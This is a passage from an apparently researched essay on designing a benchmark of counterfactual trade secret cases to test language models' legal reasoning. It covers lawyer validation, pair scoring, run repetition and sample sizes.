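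Language models often fail to make the requested change. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, compared methods for editing a text so that a classifier assigns it a different label. With Qwen3-32B, one existing method changed the predicted topic of only 16% of news articles. Their method, which gives the model feedback and lets it try again, changed 73% to 98%, depending on the kind of feedback.

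But in that study, an edit counted as successful if it changed the classifier's prediction, even if the article's topic stayed the same. A legal test built this way would favor edits that change a model's prediction over edits that change which side should win.

### Having lawyers check the edits

A lawyer should first read each story without seeing which factors it was meant to contain, and mark the ones that are present. The lawyer should then compare the two versions and decide whether the edit changed anything else that matters legally. *BLiMP-RO* (2026) describes a similar check for a Russian grammar test, in which linguistics students were asked whether each pair of sentences isolated the intended contrast.

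Researchers have had people check legal and policy cases. The criminal law test by Wang, Tian and colleagues includes 11,478 pairs that each differ in one decisive condition, and annotators who knew criminal law inspected a sample of them. Yao and colleagues got a perfect result on 70 items, but the error rate could still be as high as about 4%.

Small labeling error rates matter when a test scores pairs. If 5% of the labels are wrong and the errors are independent, a model that reasons perfectly will score only about 90% on pairs.

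Tang and Qu (2026) found in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* that using language models for this step introduces a bias. They had three models check pairs of sentences in which one was supposed to be more acceptable. When the models had to choose the better English sentence, they agreed with the majority of human judges 94% to 95% of the time, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But the models caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs whose intended answer people rejected, while one person caught 47%.

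The models also flagged many good pairs that are difficult for language models. In English and Quebec French, ten other language models were 18.9 percentage points less accurate on pairs that people accepted but the main filter flagged than on pairs the filter accepted. Deleting all the flagged pairs raised those models' accuracy by 5.6 points more than deleting random pairs. The filtering barely changed the models' ranking, so the harm is mainly to their scores.

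This casts doubt on the check in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026), a test about misogynistic language in mixed Hindi and English. A strong language model agreed with the intended labels on all 416 items, which the paper treats as independent validation. But a model that rarely rejects an intended label would probably show the same agreement.

### Four kinds of unfamiliar case

The basic test uses ordinary trade secret disputes. To find out how far a model's skill extends, the tester can change one feature of these disputes at a time:

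- Unseen combinations of factors. If the prompt includes worked examples, or if someone has trained the model on similar cases, the test cases should combine factors in new ways.
- Unfamiliar industries. The glaze formula could become a method for aligning satellite antennas, with the same factors. Neither precedent's wording is then close to the current case, which gives a comparison like Yao and colleagues' use of near-copies of other requests.
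- Another field of law, such as police stops, for which a list of factors already exists.
- An invented field whose factors favor unexpected sides.

The last one uses an imaginary guild whose law rewards sharing. Telling outsiders a secret helps the plaintiff, and keeping it in a safe helps the defendant. If the tester swaps the side that every factor favors and the winner of every precedent, every correct answer also switches sides, while open cases stay open. The reasoning is exactly as hard as before, but memories of real trade secret law now favor the wrong side. A drop in the score would therefore measure how much the model relied on those memories.

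Nobody appears to have tried this mirrored version with legal factors. Jerry Wei and colleagues ran similar experiments in which they reversed the labels on examples, but the models had to infer the reversal. In the guild test, the prompt would state which side each factor favors.

The unfamiliar industries are the easiest to combine with the basic test. Recognizing the same legal relationship in a very different setting is harder. *ARCANA* (Chen and Wang, 2026) tested something comparable by having models apply patterns from real objects and physical events to abstract grids, and the models did worse than people. That is weak evidence about law, where the factor definitions already specify what to look for.

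### Scoring pairs

Each pair consists of a label-preserving edit and a label-changing edit of the same precedent. A model gets credit for the pair only if both answers are correct. This makes simple strategies easy to recognize:

| Strategy | Items correct | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the winner of the most similar case | 50% | 0% |
| Reverse that winner whenever the facts differ | 50% | 0% |
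| Always choose the plaintiff | 50% | 0% |
| Guess at random | 50% | 25% |
| Get 90% of items right, with independent errors | 90% | 81% |

Copying always gets exactly one case in each pair wrong, so it scores worse on pairs than random guessing, which gets both cases right 25% of the time. A pair score well below 25% is therefore a sign that a model is following a fixed strategy.

The last row shows that a pair score is usually lower than an item score even if the model has no such strategy. If errors were independent, accuracies of 93.8% and 84.2% on Gardner and colleagues' movie reviews would give 79.0% of sets completely right, close to the actual 77.8%. The tester should report both scores and examine the mistakes separately for each kind of edit.

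Open cases need a third answer, that the court may decide either way. The pair can then become a set of three cases, each adding one fact to *Kiln*. The nondisclosure agreement (F4) leads to a win for the plaintiff, the hobbyists (F10) lead to a win for the defendant, and reverse engineering (F16) leaves the case open. Copying, or always giving the same answer, gets one case right in each set but never all three. Random guessing gets all three right in one set out of 27, or 3.7%.

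The prompt has to explain that "open" means the precedents don't settle the case, even if all the facts are known. Answering "open" because facts are missing would be a mistake. *WenSight-Decision-1 for Direct Decisions under E-commerce Rules* (2026) gives an example of missing facts, in which a refund goes through only if the person requesting it has permission. If nobody knows whether they do, the right response is to ask for more information.

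### How many runs and how many pairs

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested three models on 500 disputed appeals court questions, asking each model every question 20 times. Claude 3.5 changed its choice of winner at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert who reviewed pairs of conflicting answers found no unsound analysis in either. In a forced case, though, at least one of two conflicting answers must be wrong.

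A few runs can miss this kind of instability. A model that gives the same answer 90% of the time has a 59% chance of giving that answer in all of 5 runs, but only a 12% chance of giving it in all of 20. With repeated runs, the score for a pair is the product of the two success rates, so a model that gets one case right in 80% of runs and the other in 90% scores 72%.

Repeated runs don't show whether the new fact caused a change in the answer, because any edit also changes the wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in medical questions, and the model's answer changed 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing a sentence instead changed the answer 14.1% of the time, so there was no good evidence that gender mattered. They recommend comparing each edit with a harmless one that changes about as much of the text. For the hobbyist sentence, the comparison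 could be an equally long sentence about the studio's opening hours.

The number of pairs a tester needs depends on the size of the difference they want to detect. Distinguishing a true pair score of 80% from one of 90% takes about 200 pairs in each condition, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Distinguishing 80% from 85% takes about 900. Running the same 20 pairs ten times can't replace running 200 different pairs, because the results would still depend on only 20 pairs.

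Pairs based on the same precedents also tend to succeed or fail together, so the 200 pairs should come from many case bases. Yao and colleagues accounted for a similar problem by resampling whole policies when they calculated their intervals, and a legal test could resample whole case bases in the same way.

A test with the basic condition and all four kinds of unfamiliar case would need 1,000 pairs, or 2,000 edited stories. At Gardner and colleagues' usual pace, the edits would take 33 to 100 hours, and the lawyers' checks would probably take longer. With ten runs per story, each model would answer 20,000 questions.

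### What can still make a label wrong

Lawyers may disagree about whether a factor is present, as they did about F18 in *Mason*. Rewriting the disputed stories is better than discarding them, because discarding removes the cases where factors are hardest to recognize. The tester should report how many stories needed rewriting.

An edit can also imply more than its author intended. The example uses 60 hobbyists because disclosing the glaze formula to 60 tile makers would also add F20, information known to competitors. Saying that the hobbyists promised to keep the formula secret would add F12, which makes the case open. Deleting the disclosure in negotiations leaves no explanation of how the tile company got the formula, so a reader might assume it was stolen.

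Deleting a fact and denying it change the factors differently. If the story no longer mentions a safe, F6 is absent. If it says that the studio left the formula on a table for anyone to read, F6 is absent and F19 (no security measures) is present. The program that generates the cases should reject impossible combinations, such as restricted disclosures to outsiders (F12) without any disclosures (F10).

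The formal models assume that a factor always favors the same side, but its effect can depend on the other facts. Security measures normally help the plaintiff, but if the studio bought the safe the day after the leak, the purchase might suggest that the studio had been careless until then. A lawyer would notice this, but a program that only checks for F6 would still count the safe in the plaintiff's favor. Until the formal models can represent such interactions, the stories should avoid them.

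Some labels, such as those for magnitudes and reversed winners, depend on the theory of precedent. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) shows the same problem in a simple example outside the law. In a case of suspected referral abuse, "no violation" has four points and misleading advertising has three. The correct response is to do nothing under a rule that selects the highest score, but to close the account under an amended rule that gives priority to closing accounts, although the facts are identical.

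A tester can use only cases on which the result and reason models agree, so that the labels don't depend on the choice of theory, but this excludes most reversals. Alternatively, the tester can explain one theory in the prompt. This makes the labels fair, but the test then measures whether a language model can apply that theory, and judges may not treat precedents that way.

Generated stories can contain accidental clues. If the writing model tends to use "unfortunately" when the plaintiff is going to lose, the tested model could learn to rely on that word without comparing facts. The writing model should therefore never see the correct answer. The tester can check for remaining clues by removing the precedents and asking the tested model who should win. If each current case appears once with the original *Orchard* and once with the reversed version, and the correct winner changes between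 them, no strategy that ignores the precedents can get more than half of these items right.
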